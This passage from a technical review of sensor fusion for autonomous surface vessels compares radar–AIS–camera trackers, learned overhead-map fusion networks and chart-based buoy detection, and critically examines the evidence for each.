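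They also found that cameras can help when the radar merges two boats into one echo. A radar beam 3° wide is 52 m across at 1 km, so two boats side by side and 30 m apart may return a single echo somewhere between them. JIPDA allows an echo to belong to only one object, so it counts one boat as missed, and both tracks may drift towards the middle. But the boats are 1.7° apart in bearing, about four times the error of the *Megastar*'s visible-light camera. If the camera detector draws a box around each boat, the tracker can keep the two apart while the radar supplies their range.

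In *Heterogeneous multi-sensor tracking for an autonomous surface vehicle in a littoral environment*, Helgesen, Vasstein and colleagues (2022) tested the same four types of sensor on *milliAmpere* in two environments, both singly and in fusion. The environments posed such different problems that no single sensor was adequate for both. They conclude that several sensors can increase safety margins "either individually or in fusion". This supports carrying several kinds of sensor, but it does not show that the fused track is always better than the best single one. In the earlier test near Oslo, the two cameras together sometimes did worse than one camera alone. The team thought this might be because of a lack of tuning for several sensors.

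The recordings are public as Autoferry's *Maritime Sensor Fusion Benchmark Dataset*. It has nine scenarios from two partly cloudy days in May 2021, with a leisure boat, a research ship and a jetboat as targets. The radar and lidar detections are positions, while the camera detections are bearings only. In several scenarios, boats travel side by side, which can cause their radar echoes to merge. In others, the leisure boat travels directly behind the research ship, hidden from *milliAmpere*.

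A hidden boat is difficult to detect with any combination of sensors on one vessel. Radar, lidar and cameras mounted close together have nearly the same line of sight, so the research ship can block all of them at once. The tracker can then only predict the boat's position from earlier detections, which is impossible if the boat was never detected. An AIS message could still arrive if the boat has a transponder.

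The dataset does not cover fog or darkness. The NTNU doctoral thesis *Multi-Sensor Tracking for Autonomous Surface Vehicles* acknowledges that recordings like these also cannot show how tracking errors would change the ferry's own course. Testing this requires trials in which the tracker's output steers the vessel.

### Adding AIS to the tracker

AIS needs different treatment because the target itself sends the data. A boat without a transponder sends no messages, so the absence of a message is not evidence that no such boat is present. AIS messages also aren't false alarms in the radar sense, since no sensor had to pick them out from noise. Gaglione and colleagues note that someone can still deliberately transmit false information, but their tracking models leave this possibility out.

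One approach builds separate AIS and radar tracks, then merges them. Another feeds each AIS message directly into the tracker as a measurement tagged with the ship's identity number. In *Variations of Joint Integrated Data Association With Radar and Target-Provided Measurements*, Hem and Brekke (2022) tried three ways of doing this in JIPDA, and all of them improved on radar alone.

Gaglione and colleagues, who include Hem and Brekke, then compared one of these versions with a rival tracker that uses belief propagation to approximate the assignment probabilities. JIPDA did better in simulations with well-separated, turning targets. It lost some targets after nine crossed near one point. The rival kept more, but its false tracks contributed about twice as much error as JIPDA's. Hem and Brekke had earlier tested their own version of the rival's software and found it worse than JIPDA, and in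 some cases worse than radar alone. The original software beat radar alone in the same kind of simulation, so small differences between trackers may reflect the programming.

The real recording in the comparison shows how little AIS can contribute to tracking small craft. A 30-metre vessel transmitted regularly, but three fast inflatable boats sent only one AIS message in total.

For large ships, AIS positions can also carry a constant offset. Baerveldt, Shuai and Brekke note in *Improved Fusion of AIS Data for Multiple Extended Object Tracking* that the reported position may be some distance from the ship's centre, and they estimate this offset during tracking. Without such a correction, receiving more messages would not bring the track closer to the centre.

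### How NavEYE matches AIS, radar and camera

NavEYE, the Chinese shipboard system from July 2026, takes a simpler approach than JIPDA, choosing one set of pairings at each step without calculating existence probabilities. Liu and colleagues first match AIS reports to radar targets by comparing latitude, longitude, speed and course. A formula like the gate test above scales each difference by an assumed standard deviation. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for pairing two lists, then selects the matches with the smallest total scaled difference.

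The assumed standard deviations are 0.005° in latitude and longitude and 3° in course, and the gate allows a combined difference of up to three standard deviations. Two reports that otherwise agree can therefore match when they are 1.7 km apart north to south, but a course difference of more than 9° rules out a match. The course limit seems strict, given that the reference ferry's average course errors were 12° for radar and 15° for AIS. Slow or anchored ships have no steady course, which might explain why NavEYE found only 75% of the true pairs in ports.

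Across all types of water, 83% of NavEYE's AIS–radar matches were correct, and it found 80% of the true matches. JPDA found 84%, but only 58% of its matches were correct. A false match can be worse than a missing one, because it gives a radar target the name and reported course of another ship.

The second stage averages the matched positions, with weights that depend on distance. The weight of the radar is

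w_radar = σ²_AIS / (σ²_AIS + σ²_radar), with σ²_radar = σ²_base + βd²

so the radar counts for less as the distance d grows. As noted earlier, the published variances give AIS almost all of the weight even at close range. The position errors measured on the reference ferry, 215 m for radar and 87 m for AIS, would justify a radar weight of about 14%.

The fused position had an error of 70 m. An average with fixed weights had an error of 100 m, which was worse than AIS alone. The published weights cannot explain the 70 m, because a position taken almost entirely from AIS should have almost the same error as AIS. The improvement must have come from some other part of the processing, or from weights different from those printed.

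If the AIS or radar signal disappears, NavEYE blends the remaining source with a prediction from the earlier fused track, and the prediction's weight shrinks rapidly. In a simulated loss of AIS, this reduced the jump in position from 210 m to 23 m. A smooth track is easier for a planner to use, but a 210 m jump is also a sign that radar and AIS disagree, so a system that smooths it away should record the disagreement separately.

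The third stage matches the fused AIS–radar positions to camera boxes, using the bearing and distance cues described earlier. It combines the two differences in a sum with fixed weights, rejects pairs above a limit and again uses the Hungarian algorithm. Matches were correct 97% of the time in open water, 80% in ports and 75% in narrow channels. Giving each box its nearest match instead was correct only 61% of the time in ports. The distance cue mainly separates near ships from distant ones, because with NavEYE's camera a ship's waterline shifts by only about 1% of the image height between 1 km and 2 km.

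Liu and colleagues tested all this on MAPFusion, a dataset of 135 minutes of synchronised data that they recorded on a voyage near Zhoushan. They labelled 1,783 images, with 75,781 AIS–radar pairs and 5,541 pairs between camera boxes and fused positions. The camera detector scored 94% on mAP50, which summarises correct and false boxes over a range of confidence thresholds. A JIPDA tracker would instead need the detection probability at the chosen threshold, measured separately for different distances, boats and conditions.

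The matching scores also leave out the boats for which the camera matters most, because Liu and colleagues calculate the scores from camera boxes that have a known AIS or radar partner. A wooden boat that appears only in the camera image has no such partner, so NavEYE could fail to warn of it without any drop in matching accuracy.

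## Fusing sensors inside one neural network

Late fusion can miss a distant boat if the camera detector scores it at 0.3, below a threshold of 0.5, and the lidar gets only a few weak returns from it. Learned fusion applies a threshold only after one network has combined the data, so the two weak signals together can produce a detection. But the network has to learn from examples how the sensors' views line up, which a tracker calculates mostly from geometry.

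### From sensor data to an overhead map

*Multimodal and Multiview Deep Fusion for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (Dagdilelis, Grigoriadis and Galeazzi, 2025) describes a system from the Technical University of Denmark that combines data from visible-light cameras, thermal cameras and lidar into an overhead map. The map covers a 600-metre square centred on the ship, divided into cells 3 m wide. For each cell, the network estimates how likely it is to contain a moving target, a buoy, navigable water, shoreline or land.

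The first stage consists of encoders, which turn raw data into features. A feature is a list of numbers describing a small patch of the scene. The visible and thermal images go through the same pre-trained image encoder. Software sorts the lidar points into a grid seen from above and records the mean, variance, maximum and minimum height in each square. A second encoder processes this grid as if it were an image.

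The system next places the camera features on the map. A pixel gives a direction but no distance. The system calculates that direction from the camera's calibration and attaches it to the feature. The network then uses what it learned from the training maps to predict which cells along that direction the object probably occupies, rather than calculating range from the angle below the horizon.

The mechanism for this is cross-attention. At this stage the map has only 25 × 25 cells, each 24 m wide. Every cell has a query **q**, a list of numbers that represents its position and what the network has learned to look for there. Every sensor feature has a key **k** and a value **v**. The weight of feature i for a given cell is

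w_i = exp(**q** · **k**_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(**q** · **k**_j / √d)

where d is the length of the lists, and the cell receives the weighted sum Σ w_i **v**_i. Suppose the scaled scores are 3 for a hull in the visible image, 2 for the same hull in the thermal image and −1 for a patch of sky. The weights are then 72%, 27% and 1%. In the real network, each cell weighs thousands of features from all the sensors at once.

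Finally, a decoder enlarges the result to 200 × 200 cells and produces the five likelihoods. One version also combines data from three moments, 5 seconds apart, after shifting the older maps to allow for the ship's own movement.

Cross-attention compares every map cell with every feature, so the amount of computation limits the detail. Dagdilelis and colleagues shrink each image to 480 × 224 pixels. With their 94° lens, a 10-metre boat seen side-on would span about 10 pixels at 300 m but only one or two at 2 km. The map also ends 300 m from the ship, so a vessel closing at 24 knots would enter it only 24 seconds before reaching the ship. That may be enough warning for a slow harbour ferry but is far too little for a large ship at sea.

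### Six hours on a tugboat

The team recorded their data from the tug *Balder* in the Limfjord, near Aalborg, during six hours of daylight. They scored the maps by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and labelled shapes divided by the total area they cover together.

| Inputs | Boat | Buoy | Water | Shoreline | Land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible cameras | 11% | 30% | 70% | 22% | 92% |
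| Visible and thermal cameras | 13% | 32% | 78% | 23% | 93% |
| Both cameras and lidar | 15% | 34% | 80% | 26% | 95% |
| As above, with earlier moments | 17% | 36% | 85% | 27% | 96% |
| As above, corrected for ship's motion | 17% | 37% | 91% | 31% | 96% |

Every added sensor helped, but the overlap score of 17% is hard to interpret. When an object is small, even a small position error lowers the score sharply. If the label for a boat covers 4 × 2 cells and the prediction has the same shape but lies 3 m to one side, the overlap is 33%. At 6 m it is zero. A score of 17% could mean that the network marked every boat with a shape of the right size that shared 29% of its area with the label, or that it marked one boat in six perfectly and missed the rest. The first network might be useful for avoiding collisions, but the second would be dangerous, so the table is little help in judging how often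 the network misses boats.

The data are also narrow, and Dagdilelis and colleagues do not report how they divided the six hours between training and testing. If the network trained and tested on the same stretches of fjord, it could have learned where particular buoys and shorelines were, and its scores on a new route would be lower.

### Radar and charts supply the labels

The Danish network learns from labels made with radar and chart data, but does not take those data as input. The ENC gives the positions of buoys, land, shoreline and navigable water. For moving targets, the team projected the ship's X-band radar data onto the charted water and looked for echoes there. They then checked each echo against the camera images and marked the real targets with ellipses.

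This saves a great deal of labelling by hand, but the radar's misses become errors in the training labels. The camera check removes false echoes but does not add boats that returned no echo. A wooden boat that the radar missed would therefore be labelled "water", and training would push the network towards classifying such boats as water. The test could not reveal the problem, because it would count a correct detection of that boat as an error. The radar also has a minimum range of 85 m, so the nearest boats may have no labels. Labels made from AIS also omit boats that do not transmit.

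Some networks take chart data as an input. The network in *Real-Time Fusion of Visual and Chart Data for Enhanced Maritime Vision* (2025) creates a query for each charted buoy in the camera's field of view.

### Networks that take radar as an input

Much of the work on water uses radar developed for cars. For *WaterScenes* (2023), Yao, Guan and colleagues put a 77 GHz radar and a camera on a small unmanned boat in Suzhou, China. The radar delivers data 15 times a second and measures height and radial speed as well as range and bearing. But it reaches only 200 m, a distance that closes in 16 seconds at 24 knots. Ship radar works at much lower frequencies and reaches many miles, but it updates only about once every second or every few seconds and doesn't measure height. Liu and colleagues note in their review of navigation in restricted visibility that the short reach of car-type radar has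 largely confined this research to short and medium ranges.

The WaterScenes dataset has 54,120 images with matching radar data from rivers, lakes, canals and moats. Yao and colleagues projected each radar point onto the image and stored its range, elevation, speed and echo strength as four extra image layers. The network adds the radar features to the camera features with a learned weight. They tested this method with two standard detectors. The scores below are mAP50 in per cent.

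| Detector and inputs | All conditions | Poor light | Bad weather | Kayaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8-M, camera only | 84.4 | 74.8 | 79.5 | 62.5 |
| YOLOv8-M, camera and radar | 88.8 | 82.1 | 84.2 | 79.5 |
| YOLOX-M, camera only | 85.1 | 77.4 | 78.9 | 76.1 |
| YOLOX-M, camera and radar | 87.4 | 81.5 | 83.5 | 77.7 |

Radar helped both detectors more in poor light and bad weather than overall. The 17-point gain for kayaks is less convincing, because the other detector gained less than 2 points. The whole dataset contains only 374 labelled kayaks, and only a tenth of the data went into the test set. The scores also depend on boxes that people drew on the camera images. An object that was clear on radar but invisible in the image would probably have no box, so finding it with radar would not raise the score.

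*GaussianFusion++* (Bosma, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, used real marine radar with a range of 1,655 m. The recordings came from a 7.9-metre boat in Pohang, South Korea. Bosma labelled 991 ships, buoys and bridge pillars, a third of them more than 250 m away, in 258 pairs of camera images and radar scans.

The network first finds an object in the image and estimates its distance. It then combines the radar points in that direction and around that distance into a single point, giving more weight to those near the expected position. Further layers use this point to correct the object's position. In the simpler of Bosma's two designs, radar can only refine the position of an object that the camera has already found. The second design also feeds radar data into the first layers alongside the image, so radar could in principle help to find the object.

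The version with the best detection score located the objects it detected with an average position error of 10 m within 100 m, 33 m between 100 and 250 m, and 65 m beyond 250 m. The last figure is more than twice the 30 m that IMO allows a ship's radar on short range scales. That error was measured largely against radar, because Bosma used radar to place the labels of objects beyond the lidar's range. A late-fusion system that matched each camera box to the correct radar echo should therefore have had much smaller position errors at long range, although finding the correct echo is the hard part.

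Bosma trained some versions twice, which shows how much results vary between training runs of the same version. One version had a long-range error of 94 m with a standard deviation of 14 m. The Danish table gives one figure per version, so its gains of one or two points may partly be chance.

Newer designs try to estimate how reliable each sensor is. Liu and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Song and colleagues that uses car-type radar. It estimates the uncertainty of the camera and radar features and gives less weight to the degraded ones. Work on road vehicles has moved closer to the Danish layout. *CVFusion* (2025) describes a shift from projecting radar points onto the image, as in WaterScenes, to combining both sensors in an overhead map. In *Radar-Camera BEV Multi-Task Learning with Cross-Task Attention Bridge* (2026), image and radar encoders feed a shared map of 128 × 128 cells,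 which the network uses to detect objects and mark out areas of the scene. A ship version would have to cover miles instead of a stretch of road, with far fewer radar updates.

### Learned fusion compared with late fusion

None of these ship and waterway studies tests learned fusion against late fusion on the same data. The Danish team compared its network with versions that had fewer sensors, Yao and colleagues compared theirs with cameras alone, and Bosma compared several learned designs. The closest work in Liu and colleagues' review, by Farahnakian and Heikkonen in 2020, looked at combining visible and thermal images at the level of pixels, features or final decisions, but did not involve radar. It is therefore still unknown whether learned fusion would miss fewer boats than a well-tuned JIPDA tracker with the same ship sensors.

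The difference in data needs is clearer. A tracker needs detection rates, false-alarm rates and error sizes for each sensor. A fusion network needs many synchronised and labelled recordings, preferably from the same arrangement of sensors. Bosma's 258 pairs were far too few on their own. An existing road-vehicle design reached a detection score of only 0.14 when trained directly on 206 of them. It reached 0.42 after Bosma pre-trained it on 3,831 other images of maritime objects and introduced the tasks in stages. An owner who replaces a ship's radar has to measure its rates and error sizes again if the ship uses late fusion, but may need new recordings and retraining if it uses learned fusion.

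Dagdilelis and colleagues say that one advantage of their network is its resistance to calibration error. This is plausible for a constant error in the training data, because the network can learn to allow for it. Their recordings contained such errors, but they did not test the network with a deliberately misaligned camera. They randomly rotated and cropped the images during training but corrected the calibration to match, so this did not train the network to handle a wrong calibration. The coarse map also hides small errors, since a 1° error shifts an object by only about 5 m at a range of 300 m. In late fusion, software can measure a camera's misalignment from its constant bearing difference with the radar, and then correct it.

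Late fusion also makes it simpler to handle the loss of a sensor. If the lidar stops, the tracker can set the lidar's detection probability to zero and continue with detections from the other sensors. In a fusion network, the missing data change the features that reach every later layer, and the effect on the map is hard to predict without testing. The Danish team prepared for this by blacking out one or more sensors at random during training, but they report no scores with a sensor missing. The camera-only row in their table comes from a network without lidar input, so it does not show how the full network would perform if its lidar failed.

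### Does learned fusion remove the independent check?

If a late-fusion system shows open water, an engineer can check whether the radar had a track there or the camera had a box. A fusion network gives only a combined output, so the engineer can't check each sensor's result this way. The Danish team produced attention maps, which show the parts of each image that influenced a chosen area of the output map. From these, an engineer can tell whether the network relied on a sensible part of the image, but not what it would have output from the lidar alone.

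With separate channels, a developer can use a few hundred encounters to support a modest miss rate for each, but must then show that the misses are independent, which is harder. A fusion network has a single miss rate, so showing that it misses no more than one boat in 10,000 takes about 30,000 encounters.

If a fused network is trained with missing sensors, the software could get separate answers by running it once with the cameras blacked out and once with the lidar blacked out, then comparing the two maps. Bosma describes a similar technique in an earlier road-vehicle network, where the designers hid the camera image at random during training so that the network would learn to use radar. The comparison could help detect a dead sensor, but both runs would share the same decoder and training labels, so a mistake learned there could appear in both. A black image is also much easier to recognise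 than a plausible picture taken through a salty lens. Yao and colleagues show a realistic case in which water drops covered part of the lens. The camera-only detector missed the people on a boat, while the fused one found them with low confidence but still missed one. This suggests that fusion can improve robustness, but the fused detector still gives only one answer.

The better response is to run an ordinary radar tracker in parallel, with its own copy of the radar data, so that the radar result is available whatever the network outputs. A firm radar track where the network shows open water is a clear warning that one of them is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence if the network also takes radar as an input, because the same echo may have produced both results. To keep an independent camera result as well, the ship would need a separate camera detector and more computing power.

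So the claim holds only for a ship that has no separate channels running beside the fusion network. The Danish system appears well suited to keeping separate channels, since its network does not use live radar. Dagdilelis and colleagues even suggest using the network's maps to diagnose faults in the ship's radar, which could work well if the radar breaks down after training. But if a type of low wooden boat rarely returned an echo in the training recordings, the network may have learned to map such boats as water, and then neither the network nor the radar would show the boat.

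## Charts as a prior and as a check

Designers use the charted positions of the coast, quays and buoys in three ways. As a mask, they remove echoes from land and rule out positions where no vessel could float. As a prior, they tell the camera detector where to expect each charted buoy while it processes the image. As a check, they are left out of detection and compared afterwards with the detections, to see whether the detector found the charted objects that should have been in view. One electronic navigational chart (ENC) can serve all three purposes, but masks and priors put chart data into the detections, which makes a later comparison with the chart a weaker test.

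### Masks can hide boats near the shore

A quay returns much stronger echoes than a kayak beside it, and a tracker given both will start tracks on the quay. Meyers, McCord and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A COLREGs Compliant Autonomous Surface Vessel in a Constrained Channel*, removed land echoes for a small robotic boat on the Charles River in Boston. Their software joins neighbouring radar echoes into one shape and lays it over a map. If any part of the shape touches land, the software treats the whole shape as land and passes only the remaining shapes to the tracker.

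A boat close to the bank can disappear this way because its echo merges with the bank's. Meyers and colleagues observed this, typically for a single scan, and their tracker fills the gap by predicting the boat's position. That works for a boat passing near the bank, but a boat leaving a berth has no track to predict from.

Land echoes also spread beyond the land, so masks usually extend some way into the water. Dalhaug, Stahl and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Shore Mapping for Detection and Tracking of Vessels*, show that this margin can remove boats as well as land. They used lidar on a prototype ferry to track a kayak and a day cruiser near a dock. Without a map, the tracker produced 33 tracks where there should have been 6. With a shore map from OpenStreetMap, which they used in place of an official ENC, it still produced 22, because the map left out some structures. A more detailed map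 with a 2-metre margin removed the land but also some of the boats. The tracker never started a track for a few boats, and it started one for the kayak only after the kayak had moved well clear of the dock.

The team solved this with a precise map that has no margin. It divides the area into cells half a metre wide and marks a cell as fixed structure if the lidar hits it in at least 40% of the frames over five seconds. A neural network also searches the camera images for boats, and any cell where it finds one during those five seconds stays out of the map. With this map, the tracker picked up the kayak while it was still right next to the dock.

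However, this method makes the lidar depend on the camera detector. If the detector misses a docked boat throughout the five seconds, the boat can become part of the map. The tracker will then discard the boat's lidar echoes on later trips too.

Masks made from old radar data have a similar weakness. *A Scalable Hybrid Track-Before-Detect Tracking System* (2025) describes a mask that uses the median of many past scans and suppresses buoys and dykes as well as land. A median keeps whatever was present in more than half of the scans, so a boat that usually lies at the same mooring could end up in the mask. The masked radar data also cannot show whether a buoy is still in place. Software can avoid both problems by labelling the echoes inside the mask instead of deleting them.

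For camera detections, the mask has to allow for error in the estimated range. The 175 m error calculated earlier for a ship at 2 km could make a boat 100 m off a beach appear to be on land. The software should reject a camera detection as "on land" only if it lies further inland than the likely range error.

### A network that takes buoys as queries

The network in *Real-Time Fusion of Visual and Chart Data for Enhanced Maritime Vision* (Kreis and Kiefer, 2025) uses the chart as a prior to label buoys in live video, so that a helmsman can see which buoy is which.

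The design starts from DETR, a type of detector that normally uses 100 to 300 general queries, any of which can end up on any object in the image. Kreis and Kiefer replace these with one query for each charted buoy nearby. The steps are:

1. The software looks up the buoys around the boat in a NOAA database and keeps those that could be in the camera's view. The limits are generous, so that small errors in position or heading do not exclude a visible buoy.
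2. A small network turns each buoy's distance and bearing into a query.
3. The queries collect features from the image by cross-attention, the same mechanism that the Danish tugboat system uses to fill its map.
4. For each buoy, the network returns a box and a visibility score between 0 and 1.

Each box already belongs to a chart marker, so no separate matching step is needed.

Kreis and Kiefer filmed 47 video sequences from rented boats along the US east coast. These gave 6,257 training images and 1,052 validation images, with 10,977 labelled navigation aids. They compared two versions of the network with two baselines. Both baselines run an ordinary detector without the chart, work out each buoy's position, and then match the positions to the chart with the Hungarian algorithm. One calculates the position from the buoy's angle below the horizon, and the other uses a distance that the detector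 has learned to estimate.

In the results below, precision (P) is the share of reported buoys that are correct, recall (R) is the share of visible charted buoys that the method finds, and F1 combines them as 2PR / (P + R). Overlap is the mean intersection over union of the boxes.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position from angle, then matching | 0.440 | 0.675 | 0.533 | 0.528 |
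| Learned distance, then matching | 0.826 | 0.890 | 0.857 | 0.727 |
| Chart queries, DETR version | 0.859 | 0.869 | 0.864 | 0.729 |
| Chart queries, RT-DETR version | 0.905 | 0.881 | 0.893 | 0.744 |

The chart queries mainly reduced false reports. The learned-distance baseline found slightly more of the buoys and did best on distant ones. All the scores come from one video, so differences of one or two points mean little.

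Even the lead of the RT-DETR version is uncertain. It depends on how many image points each query samples. F1 was 0.857 with 8 points, the same as the learned-distance baseline, and 0.893 with 64. The 64-point scores are identical to those in the main comparison, so Kreis and Kiefer appear to have chosen this setting on the test video itself.

### The MaCVi 2026 challenge

A larger test followed in 2026, when a workshop made the task a competition, described in *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues, 2026). Each method receives an image and a list of charted buoys, and must draw boxes around the visible ones and match each box to the right buoy on the list. The dataset had 4,285 training images, 904 validation images and 924 private test images. The overall score is the average of F1 and the overlap of the matched boxes.

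| Entry | Precision | Recall | F1 | Overlap | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HD Korea Shipbuilding (1st) | 0.925 | 0.693 | 0.793 | 0.737 | 0.765 |
| Carrillo-Perez (2nd) | 0.856 | 0.760 | 0.806 | 0.672 | 0.739 |
| Xidian University (3rd) | 0.411 | 0.383 | 0.396 | 0.371 | 0.383 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.314 | 0.293 | 0.303 | 0.364 | 0.333 |

The winning method first finds the skyline to correct for the boat's roll, then uses calibration curves learned from the training data to predict which region of the image should contain each charted buoy. A detector searches the whole image and enlarged crops of these regions. The Hungarian algorithm assigns the resulting boxes to chart markers, and a trained filter removes doubtful pairs. The method scored 0.885 on the public validation images but 0.765 on the private test, so it may have been partly fitted to the public data.

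The second-placed method, described in *Improved Vision-to-Chart Buoy Association with Learned World-to-Image Projection* (Carrillo-Perez, 2026), changes the organisers' network only slightly. It adds a small network that uses the buoy's distance and bearing and the boat's pitch, roll and heading to predict the point in the image where the buoy meets the water. This point becomes part of the buoy's query. The median prediction error was 18.4 pixels in images 960 pixels wide. The method's overall score was 0.7386, with an F1 of 0.8055.

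Kiefer and colleagues conclude that this kind of explicit geometry is especially effective, but the evidence from the second-placed method is weaker than it looks in the table. Carrillo-Perez retrained the organisers' network with the same training settings but without the predicted point, and it scored 0.719 on the validation images, against 0.746 with the point. Most of the large gap to the baseline in the table therefore probably came from better training, and less than three points from the geometry.

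The ranking is also a poor guide to safety. The top-ranked method had tighter boxes, but it missed 31% of the visible charted buoys, while the second-placed method missed 24%. The second method might be the better choice for checking whether a buoy is in place.

### How a prior weakens the test

Suppose a buoy has broken loose and drifted away. A detector that doesn't use the chart is unlikely to draw a box at the empty charted position. But a detector that receives this position as input may mistake a wave or a patch of glare there for the buoy. Comparing its output with the chart would then not reveal the error, because both show the buoy at its old position.

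Suppose, for illustration, that both detectors find a buoy 90% of the time when it is in place. When it is missing, the detector without the chart draws a false box at the charted position 2% of the time, and the detector with the chart does so 30% of the time. A box from the detector without the chart then multiplies the odds that the buoy is in place by 0.9 / 0.02 = 45, while a box from the detector with the chart multiplies them by only 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. Out of 100 missing buoys, the detector without the chart would reveal 98 and the detector with it 70.

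Nobody seems to have measured how often a chart-query network reports a buoy that is on the chart but not in the water. A developer could measure this by adding invented buoys to the chart data and counting how many the network reports as visible. The precision of 0.905 suggests that the network does not confirm every marker. But some of the markers it rejects may be so far away, or so close to the edge of the view, that distance and bearing alone rule them out.

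More fundamentally, the network can report only as many objects as there are charted buoys nearby. Where no buoys are charted, it has no queries and reports nothing, however many boats are ahead. Kreis and Kiefer also trained it to ignore buoys that are missing from the chart. Restricting it to charted buoys is sensible for labelling video, because each label needs a chart entry, but a ship also needs a general detector to avoid collisions.

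The two baselines are better suited to testing because they detect objects first and use the chart afterwards. A box with no chart marker remains visible as an unexplained object, and a marker with no box as a possibly missing buoy. The learned-distance baseline also found as many buoys as the networks with chart queries, so separating detection from chart use need not reduce accuracy much. *Cyber-resilience for marine navigation by information fusion and change detection* (2022) uses the same order with radar, tracking buoys first and then using them as landmarks to estimate the ship's position.

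Even a clean test covers only charted objects. Missing several buoys in a row can be a sign of camera failure, but detecting them is little evidence that the system will detect boats, because a detector that finds every large red buoy may still miss a low grey boat.

### A boat moored beside a buoy

An autonomous ferry is travelling at 12 knots towards a charted buoy 800 m ahead. A small motorboat is moored 14 m to the right of the buoy, or 1° to the right as seen from the ferry. The ferry's heading sensor reads 1° too low, so the software calculates the buoy's position as 1° too far to the right, where the boat is.

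A chart-query network has one query for this buoy, so it can return only one box. Whether it puts that box on the buoy or on the boat, the ferry records the buoy as seen and has no record of a boat. A more exact prior would not necessarily help, because in an image 960 pixels wide with a 60° field of view, 1° is about 15 pixels, less than the median error of the point that Carrillo-Perez's network predicts.

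The radar may not help either, because the boat and the buoy are so close together that they could return a single echo. If the ferry masks charted buoys to keep them out of the tracker, the mask also removes this echo, and the tracker gets no radar detection of the boat.

A general detector without chart input could return two boxes 1° apart. The software can match one to the charted buoy and treat the other as a possible vessel. If the boat hides the buoy, the detector may find only the boat. Matching by position alone would then label the boat as the buoy. Software that also compares the class would keep the boat as an unexplained vessel and list the buoy as unseen, which is safer.

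The mistake matters if the boat casts off. The ferry will reach the buoy in about 130 seconds, less than the three minutes the IMO allows for a motion prediction. If the software had kept the boat as a separate object from the start, the planner could already have left room for it.

### Errors in the chart and in its alignment

A test also needs a tolerance for chart error, and the chart provides one only for some objects. IHO divides surveyed areas into five quality categories and uses a sixth for unassessed areas. The best category requires accurate positions and depths and a survey that detects significant seafloor features. IHO's *Guidelines for Allocation of CATZOC* (2025) tells hydrographic offices how to assign the categories, and software can read them from the ENC.

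The categories cover depths and underwater features such as rocks, but not the accuracy of the high-water line, wharves or navigation aids, which are the objects a camera can see. Rogier Broekman, who led the IHO group on data quality, has said that autonomous ships will need a machine-readable measure of quality. The existing categories do not provide such a measure for testing a camera detector against buoys and quays.

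Drifting buoys are also a problem. Kreis and Kiefer report that all their methods had trouble when a buoy was far from its charted position, especially at close range. Close range is harder because a buoy 30 m to one side of its charted position is 8.5° off in bearing at 200 m, but only 1.7° off at 1 km.

Errors in the ship's own position and heading also shift the charted objects in the image. For small angles in radians, the bearing error is about

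Δβ ≈ δψ + e / R

where δψ is the heading error, e is the sideways error in the ship's position and R is the distance to the object. (The signs depend on the convention.) A heading error of 1° shifts every buoy by 1°. A position error of 10 m shifts a buoy by 0.6° at 1 km and by 2.9° at 200 m, and a GNSS failure can cause much larger shifts. If only one buoy is out of place, the others still match.

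The software can therefore often tell which kind of error it has when several buoys are in view at different distances, but not when there is only one. Kreis and Kiefer's learned-distance baseline corrects its heading from matches it classes as reliable, which works only if those matches are right. In the ferry example, matching the boat to the buoy would make the heading look correct despite the 1° error.

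### A harbour chart that looks for discrepancies

Harbours change faster than their charts are updated. Petersen, Pieper and colleagues (2025) give the example of Jarßum Harbour in Emden, Germany, in *Enhancing Situation Awareness for Safe Maritime Navigation*. The ENC shows a large crane there without its full shape or measurements. It also shows a pontoon at a fixed position, although the pontoon can move along the quay.

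One proposal is a high-resolution chart that ships would update as they pass through the harbour. Lidar would measure the shape and position of each object, a camera network would classify it, and radar would help in bad weather. The software would then compare each object's class, position and shape with the electronic navigational chart (ENC). If they agree within set tolerances, the chart stays unchanged. If the position or shape differs too much, the software corrects the entry, and if there is no matching entry, it adds one. The software would ignore objects that appear only briefly. A shore station would combine the data and send the updated chart to other ships, including those without such sensors.

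The trial in Jarßum tested only part of this. The research vessel *Sally* mapped the crane with lidar and satellite positioning, without radar or automatic object detection. The lidar data showed five structures in each of the crane's two foundations, where the ENC showed two. Petersen and colleagues put the maximum position error at just under 1.5 m for an object 50 m away. A heading error of up to 1° accounts for about 0.9 m of that error and would add nearly 9 m at 500 m. The trial shows that a passing ship can measure structures missing from a chart, but it doesn't show that software can reliably find the differences by itself.

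The proposed comparison also starts from the objects that the sensors detect, so it can find a crane that is missing from the chart but has no step for a charted buoy that no sensor detects. To add that step, the software would have to work out which charted objects should have been visible, given the range, the weather and any ships in the way.

Boats moored in the same place for weeks are another difficulty, because they would pass the check that filters out brief appearances. If the camera network failed to recognise one of them as a boat, the software could add it to the shared chart as a fixed structure. Ships using this chart as a mask would then discard the boat's echoes, even if their own radar and lidar detected it clearly.

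## Deciding what to believe when channels disagree

If the radar tracks an echo ahead and the camera detector finds nothing there, the ship may have to act before anyone knows which is right. On a conventional bridge, the officer decides. The IMO radar standard requires an alert when the radar loses a target it was tracking, but not when radar and AIS stop matching. An autonomous ship's software needs a rule for such conflicts before the ship sails.

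### What a disagreement can mean

Every conflict has explanations that let the ship safely carry on and explanations that do not.

| Conflict | Harmless explanations | Dangerous explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | Glare, a breaking wave, a seabird | A low boat whose echo the radar has lost among the waves |
| Radar only | Waves, rain, a reflection from the ship's own structure | An unlit boat, or a type of boat the network does not recognise |
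| AIS only | A ship behind a headland, a "virtual" buoy that exists only as a radio message | A ship that both sensors have missed, or one transmitting a wrong position |
| Charted buoy not detected | Another ship is in the way | A drifting buoy, a failing camera, an error in the ship's own position |
| Same object, different positions | Rough camera range, an old AIS message | Two vessels that the software has merged into one |
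| Same object, different types | A distant ship that is hard to classify | A false AIS identity, or a match to the wrong vessel |

A missing report matters only if the channel could have produced one. *Multi-Target Tracking and Detection, fusing RADAR and AIS Signals* (Miao, El Amam and colleagues, 2020) simulates ten targets, including one without AIS and another that is invisible to all three of the radar's frequency bands. By contrast, a missing radar echo from a nearby tanker in calm water is strong evidence that something is wrong.

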